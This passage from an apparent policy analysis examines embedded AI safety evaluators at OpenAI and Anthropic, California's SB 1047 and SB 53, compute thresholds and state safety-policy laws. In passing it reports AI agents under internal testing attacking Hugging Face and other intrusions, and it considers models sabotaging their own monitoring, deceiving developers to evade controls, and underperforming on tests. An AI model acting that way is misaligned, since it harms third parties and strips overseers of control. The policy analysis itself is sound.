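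Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the events of July, because OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, the committee would learn of it, but Hugging Face would not.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American radio network NPR, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the messaging system that the company's staff use to discuss their work. She values conversations with employees because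 employees point out an evaluator's blind spots.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

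Her argument is reasonable when the question is already known. An evaluator checking whether OpenAI's tests catch deception needs the tests and the models, but could manage without years of office messages. But staff had not thought to look for the summer's worst failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the new access should help assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Such failures are much harder to find when the company has chosen the topic, the documents and the people in advance.

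The programme therefore falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also notes that OpenAI linked it to the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord's wording is vague enough for the programme to satisfy, but the programme does not meet the "employee-like" standard in Altman's pledge.

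### The dismissed researchers

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After their dismissal, the three said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. When the terms appeared, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

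OpenAI's answer, in the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, is about the programme and its lack of precedents. The report gives no reason for the dismissals. Korbak's contact with evaluators is not evidence that he lost his job because of it, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly. But he knew from the inside what the investigators of the breach had needed, so his view of the new terms carries some weight whatever the reason he left.

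The dismissals could affect the assessments even if they had nothing to do with evaluators, because an employee with a concern may wonder about the consequences of sharing it. Under Apollo's terms, if someone not on the approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee cannot discuss a concern with an assessor in private first. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove much of this difficulty without giving evaluators more documents.

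### Friends, funders and small teams

Even an evaluator with excellent access may be too close to the company it evaluates. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Under the independence standards that bind accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people whose books he was checking would have to step aside. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet those standards, it would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

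In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

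A reviewer under Anthropic's control would probably not have published that criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, and a sceptic could say that a friendly reviewer finds it easy to criticise a method when it shares the conclusion. A harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

According to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has an unusual commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and for cooling-off periods, which in other fields delay moves between an overseer and the company it oversees.

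METR and Transluce have mostly avoided taking payment from the developers they evaluate. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept compensation for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It also has roughly $71 million in funding commitments, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR comes close to the financial independence that Barkett and colleagues recommended, but its access still depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic can ask METR's staff to leave regardless of how much funding METR has from donors.

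The size of the teams is another concern. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

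Both men have a point, because finding a flaw takes far fewer people than ruling flaws out. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If the employee had found none, that would have been little evidence about the parts nobody had examined. Readers can therefore give more weight to a small team's report of flaws than to its failure to find any.

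### The first findings from inside

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the new access, which examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a dangerous model depend partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.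 Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A speed-up in one company's research is narrower than the overall pace of progress, so the 1.97 figure does not establish that Anthropic was about to cross its threshold. But the public statement made Anthropic look further from the threshold than the private one did, and outsiders learned of the difference because an independent reader had seen both.

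However, they could not see much of the evidence behind METR's own judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

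For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That power is much wider than the one it had described three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow, predefined categories. The first assessment may have run under separate terms, and research methods are unusually sensitive. Even so, anyone who relied on the October announcement would have expected to read more.

METR had less access in its earlier work than it had in November, but it could show readers more of the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, much of which had several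 plausible readings. Readers who can't examine that evidence have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's friendships and finances matter more.

### Why they are not bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair in one respect, since examiners and embedded evaluators both learn things that no outsider could discover from published documents, and both can raise a problem before it harms the public.

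METR does not have the legal powers of federal bank examiners. A bank in the United States cannot turn examiners away or choose which of its employees they may question. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, and in serious cases remove its executives. METR's researchers are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. If they concluded that a model was sabotaging its own monitoring, they could warn the managers and publish the warning, but they couldn't delay the model. Gyges observes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

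In the two-developer game, embedded evaluators raise p, the chance of detection. They add little to F, the penalty, beyond embarrassment and whatever a regulator or court does with their findings.

Bank examiners also come in larger numbers. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of several American bank regulators, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase, but they did not prevent the bank's trading losses of more than $6 billion that year. Legal powers can also fail if nobody uses them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

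Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank normally stay confidential. METR publishes its findings and can tell readers when a company has stopped it from publishing more. An arrangement that combined an examiner's right of entry with METR's right to speak publicly would be stronger than either alone, but only a government could grant the right of entry.

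### Which version becomes the norm?

Anthropic and OpenAI now use "embedded" for quite different arrangements, and comparing them can be useful while the terms are unsettled. METR works at both companies under different conditions, so it can compare which restrictions hindered its work. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI will have been right to withhold any document that turns out not to matter, and the next agreement can include those that do.

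Because METR has staff inside both companies, it could also give Anthropic the evidence about rivals that Anthropic wants before adopting some of its stronger safeguards. METR could confirm that both companies had a certain safeguard without revealing how either had built it. The companies would have to permit this, and they already worry that embedded staff will carry secrets to competitors.

The weaker version could spread. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord, so they too need an external auditor or evaluator. Any of them could copy OpenAI's six-week pilot, with approved contacts and a ban on publishing about internal models, and truthfully announce that it had embedded evaluators. Customers and legislators who did not read the terms would see no difference between that and METR's position at Anthropic. OpenAI would then have less reason to improve its terms, and Anthropic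 would be conceding more than its rivals for the same credit.

Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions before this happens. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR added that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

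Some of these conditions would be safer to write into law than others. A legislature that copied the November agreements would lock in details that the signatories call a first attempt, and a developer could treat six weeks as all the law required. Even METR's standard of employee-like access could become outdated if AI agents come to do most of a laboratory's work, since access to what human employees can see might then reveal little. A duty to let evaluators disclose every refusal and redaction would stay useful for longer, because it applies to whatever they are examining.

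Such a duty would leave each company free to choose its evaluator, so a company that dislikes criticism could choose a more lenient one. The duty would also have to stop a developer from ending an assessment just before it produced unfavorable findings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly promised to let its evaluators stay until they finish. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not yet settled the details.

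## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the risk of legislating too early

In 2024, California's legislature tried to turn several voluntary norms into law with a single bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety policies, test their models before release, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters and opponents had argued about whether it was too early for such a law, and some of their predictions can now be checked against later events.

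### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant a model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, using computing power worth more than $100 million. The bill also covered large modifications of such models.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how staff would test for dangerous capabilities and when they would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it. The developer could choose its own tests. It had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, leaving out only confidential information and anything that might endanger the public.

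Under the bill, a developer had to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to record its tests so that others could repeat them, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

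The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply.

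One clause of SB 1047 would have given voluntary norms legal weight without fixing their content. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. If the leading companies had adopted better tests, a company that kept the old ones would have looked careless. But the comparison could also have lowered the standard. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under the clause, a rival without such a pledge would then have found its protocol easier to defend.

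### From enforcement to deterrence

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, and allowed the state to sue companies for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support this version, and asked legislators to replace enforcement before harm with deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not prescribe its contents. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

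Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, yet applying it to a single product launch still exposed many ambiguities. It warned that state officials who had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things and risk "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

Deterrence works only if companies fear a catastrophe enough to spend money on preventing it, and a company that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will spend little. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $100 billion would lose no more from causing $500 billion of damage than from causing $100 billion.

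Anthropic got much of what it wanted in the amendments to SB 1047. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists the changes made by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. He also let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, because they may not know in advance which tests a model will need.

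The amended bill kept the yearly audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any law should be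 based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

These objections are hard to satisfy together. A bill that also covered small models would have reached start-ups and independent developers, whom many opponents wanted to protect. The complaint about strict standards is also debatable. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom's doubts about compute thresholds have proved sounder.

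### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* that SB 1047 was premature. He wrote while the bill was pending, when no available model was large enough for it to cover. If later models did prove dangerous, he expected the evidence to help legislators write a more precise law and to push the federal government to act, which he thought better suited to the task than California. In his view, waiting would be a mistake only if three things were all true:

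- Models would leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody would control those models adequately.
- Governments would remain indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first of these the most believable, but thought the combination very unlikely. If the three were independent and had, for illustration, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance of all three would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. But a sudden leap would leave companies and governments less time to react, which might raise the other two probabilities to 60% each and the combined chance to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%. Even 6% may be too high a risk to accept if nobody can undo the result.

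The events of 2026 support part of Ball's argument. The federal government showed concern about frontier models when Trump signed his order on testing them, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the order kept testing voluntary, and developers controlled their models less well than Ball had expected. He had reasoned that companies could monitor their customers and stop those who misused a model, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so no customer was involved.

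Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define what they want to regulate. The European Union first designed its AI Act around particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, with a threshold based on training compute. Soon afterwards, developers began to gain more from the computing power that models use when they answer. Officials can't easily foresee such changes, because the same chips serve many purposes. If they wait for effects on jobs or economic growth, they may find out too late.

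A legislature could instead pass a law that takes effect only when models reach a certain level of capability. Leicht doubts this would work. Companies would not know when a vague condition had been met, and a developer could evade a precise test by making a capable model do badly on it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

But Leicht still wants governments to act. He opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he supports safety protocols, reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations, which make sense however developers build their models. SB 1047 contained versions of all four. His argument therefore counts more against the bill's definition of a covered model than against the duties the bill imposed.

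### The case for acting

Supporters of the bill thought that voluntary norms would not last. In a statement after the veto, Senator Wiener said that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its central promise in 2026 without breaking any law, but OpenAI stopped some work voluntarily.

Another argument for acting early is that a legislature can amend a bad law, but nobody can reverse a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. The argument is sound, but amendment can be slow. After the veto, it took exactly a year for Newsom to sign a narrower replacement, SB 53, even though both he and the Legislature had wanted a law. Replacing a bad rule could take much longer if established companies profited from it.

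A weak early law might also lead to a stronger one by giving officials experience and making regulation seem normal, or it might convince legislators that they have already dealt with the problem. Psychologists have tested whether people are more willing to grant a large request after granting a small one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Because the experiments studied individuals, even a clear result would have been weak evidence about legislatures.

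A proposal posted online in 2026 would have California start with a stronger rule than SB 1047, requiring an independent audit before each major release. The developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are below a set limit, and a regulator could block the release if the auditor found the case inadequate. The rule would at first apply to the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance once a year and could not have stopped a release.

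In the game with two developers, a regulator who can block untested models removes the gain from skipping tests, so even a small penalty would be enough to deter it. The proposal also reduces the risk of freezing safety norms, because it requires an argument about safety instead of a named test, and an expert committee could tighten or relax the standard. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, and a regulator cannot block a release without one. Suitable auditors are scarce, and many depend on contracts with the companies they would judge. An audit before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

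### How compute thresholds became less accurate

Training a model takes about 6 operations for each parameter (a learned number in the model) and each token of training text. The computer uses roughly two of these operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

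That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 1047 and other American texts. A model trained on the same text would need more than about 830 billion parameters to cross the American threshold.

Legislators had good reasons to choose this measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that larger training runs had produced more capable models in a fairly predictable way, so a threshold let regulators concentrate on a few wealthy companies and leave others alone. A developer can also estimate whether it will cross the threshold before training begins, and would find it harder to disguise $100 million of spending on computing than to manipulate a test score.

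Training compute, a measure SB 1047 relied on, began to lose accuracy as a guide to a model's capability almost as soon as California's legislators passed the bill. Two weeks later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. If such a model writes fifty times as much reasoning to solve a harder problem, it uses roughly fifty times as much computing power, but its training compute stays the same.

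Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so a law that counts all training compute should include it. But it can improve a model more per operation than further training on text, which makes the total a poorer guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the link between compute and capability had weakened but not disappeared.

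### Who can change a threshold

Most of these texts included some way to correct the figure.

| Text | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The Secretary of Commerce | Trump revoked the order in January 2025, with the figure still in place |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The European Commission | Apparently unchanged |
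| SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus a cost of $100 million | A state agency, every year, with a board's approval | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The Legislature, with advice from a state department | Apparently unchanged |

None of these powers seems to have changed a threshold yet, so there is little evidence that update clauses prevent freezing. The EU depends least on its threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and that the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. But it expects officials to rely on the threshold in practice, since they have too few staff to examine every model.

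SB 1047's update clause let officials change the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both to be covered. Suppose that 10<sup>18</sup> operations cost $1, so that $100 million buys exactly 10<sup>26</sup>. If the price then halves, a model that takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs only $75 million and is exempt, however low officials set the compute threshold. Officials could have exempted more models, but only the Legislature could have extended coverage to the cheap, dangerous ones that worried Newsom.

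SB 53 gives officials even less power. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on redefining which companies the bill covers. Legislators would then have to pass an amendment. This is slower than an agency decision, though it also makes it harder for companies to get the definition narrowed without public debate.

An inaccurate threshold does less damage when officials use it only to decide who must publish a safety policy than when they use it to decide which models are safe. In the first case, some developers escape a fairly light duty or bear it unnecessarily. In the second, officials might approve a dangerous model because its training took too few operations to reach the threshold.

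### Tests that expired

Two well-known tests suggest how quickly a legally required test might have become outdated. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, the same month California's legislature passed SB 1047. It consists of 500 real software problems that human reviewers had checked for fairness. A model has to fix each one, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Developers soon treated it as a standard measure of coding ability.

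In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on it after an audit. Some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, so the models' scores partly reflected memorization. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

Suppose a 2024 law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored 85% or more on this test. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the set, so a model that failed those and solved all the others would score 83.6% and be exempt, while a weaker model that had memorised enough answers might be covered. Specialists had checked the problems before publication, so a legislature would have had little reason to expect another test to be more reliable.

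METR's measurements had a different kind of limit. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". If a law had required safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR could not have determined whether a model was at 20 hours or 60.

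Neither test was designed to determine whether a model is safe, and no law depended on either. Both organisations could therefore announce the problems with their tests and stop using them. SB 1047 would have allowed this too, since it required developers to choose and record tests but did not name any. The bill was much more likely to freeze the definition of a covered model than the tests.

### What the bill might have changed in 2026

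The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would have made little difference in the summer of 2026. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic had asked for 15 days instead, arguing that a short deadline could distract the people responding to an incident. Anthropic identified its models' three intrusions on 24 July 2026 and told the public on 30 July. SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general by 27 July if the intrusions counted as increasing the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it.

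The audits might have mattered more. An auditor examining a developer's protocol in early 2026 could have asked who was monitoring models under test, though one following a checklist might not have. A gap in that monitoring allowed the attack on Hugging Face to go unnoticed inside OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the state could have fined either company afterwards, because the bill's main duties concerned critical harms and the intrusions caused far less damage.

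### How the arguments have moved

Ball has since turned from when to legislate to how to build institutions that can change their standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that governments license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would receive some protection from lawsuits. Joining would be optional, so the proposal is compatible with his earlier opposition to mandatory standards.

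When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it welcomed the bill's reliance on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's SB 1047. That description fits the early versions of SB 1047 better than the final one, which Anthropic had praised in an August 2024 letter for leaving the details of safety protocols to companies. In that letter, Anthropic also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, which would be August 2026 at the earliest. By that month, Anthropic was about to let METR's staff work inside the company, a check before harm occurs that no law required.

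Newsom's position is the hardest to reconcile with his 2024 veto message. He signed SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's yearly audits but kept its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

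## State laws that hold companies to their own published policies

SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, turned a voluntary norm into a legal duty without specifying most of its content. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety policies as an "industry best practice", but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January 2026, large developers have had to write a safety policy, publish it and comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

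### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any reinforcement learning or other training added later. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". Only large developers have to publish a safety policy, and only they face civil penalties. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue must still report on its models and on serious incidents.

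A large developer's policy must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks from models used only internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject. It could probably satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them, but it could not omit the subject.

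All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

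On or before the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A delay of several weeks, like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be a violation for any model the law covers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

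The attorney general can seek that $1 million for each missing document, unreported incident, materially false statement about catastrophic risk or failure to follow the company's own policy. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, takes in $1 million every 17.5 hours.

### Incidents and the employees who report them

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

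The definition is narrow, and the Hugging Face attack may fall outside it. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so a report would have been due by 4 August if the attack qualified. Three of the act's four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers for the state and for OpenAI could reasonably disagree about whether the agents met those conditions.

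Employees may know about problems that don't appear in any report. SB 53 forbids developers to silence staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, or punish them for a disclosure, if those staff reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. If such an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

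The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. Embedded evaluators are not on that list, so an OpenAI engineer who took a concern to Apollo's team would have to look for protection elsewhere in the law. The late amendments also removed contractors from the clause.

### One change of policy, step by step

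A developer's policy might promise four weeks of testing by biologists before every release. If its executives replaced this with one week of automated testing on 1 March, the change would almost certainly be material, so the company would have 30 days, until 31 March, to publish the new policy and a justification for the change.

The company doesn't need anybody's approval and doesn't have to wait. It could release a model on 2 March with a report summarising the one-week test, while still promising four weeks of testing on its website. The act does not settle which version would bind the company in the meantime.

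The act also sets no standard for the justification. The company might write that automated testing finds the same failures and have the results to prove it. That would be an honest revision, though the company could keep the results private. If it had no such results, the attorney general could seek a penalty for a false statement. But the company might also write, truthfully, that a rival had released a model without this testing and that it could no longer accept the delay. The norm would then have eroded even though the company had complied with the law.

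Under SB 53, companies can therefore weaken their safety commitments as long as they disclose the change and are honest about it. In the game with two developers, a company is penalised for secretly skipping a test it has promised, but if it first withdraws the promise and explains why, it suffers only reputational damage.

Catching unexplained changes is still useful because, on a strict reading, developers' explanations left out most of the weakenings that Zhu found in their policies. Under SB 53, the attorney general could argue that each material change needs its own justification, which would make many of these omissions violations. The argument might fail, because the act doesn't define "material" and doesn't require developers to list their changes. Readers may still have to compare the old and new versions line by line.

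The duty also applies only to the document that is the company's policy under the act. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause from the voluntary document. Publishing two documents makes it harder for the law to hold a company to its most ambitious promises, but it also showed the value of the ten headings. Anthropic had said that the compliance document covered the radiological and nuclear risks it dropped from the voluntary one, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

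### Do binding promises make companies promise less?

Like the law on deceptive statements, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, and its small fine adds to the problem. If delaying a model's release by a month would cost a developer $50 million, a $1 million penalty gives it little reason to keep a promise to delay. Its lawyers may still advise it to delete the promise, since a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and deleting it costs almost nothing. Companies could then drop their expensive promises because of the law, without the law ever having made them keep one.

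Vague wording can also let a company avoid being held to its policy. In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had treated as High in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A company has little reason to write a clearer framework if it can win such disputes by pointing to ambiguities in the current one.

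The policies give the objection only weak support so far. Between version 2.2 of its policy (2025) and version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in some cases. To prove a breach of the new wording, a state would have to show that managers had not considered pausing strongly enough. But Anthropic did not cite liability in California as a reason for the change, and it had written a different policy for SB 53.

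Other companies weakened their policies before the law existed. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and xAI removed its capability thresholds that August, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Since then, OpenAI has put its new monitoring rules in a blog post instead of its framework, perhaps to avoid a binding promise or perhaps because it was in a hurry after the attack. No source establishes that SB 53 caused any of these changes.

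Blog posts also carry some legal risk. The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Supporters of this kind of law can reply that a government can require minimum content later. Once every large developer has to publish a policy, officials can see which practices are common and which promises companies have dropped, and can then require the ones that matter. Schuett and colleagues recommended this path from principles to rules. But in California only the Legislature can add such requirements, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to set minimum content. Companies that have dropped a promise can also argue against restoring it by law on the grounds that hardly anyone in the industry follows the practice.

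### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 in most respects but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can issue regulations under the act, so New York is better placed than California to tighten its requirements without new legislation. No one has yet tested how far the office could go in prescribing what a safety policy contains.

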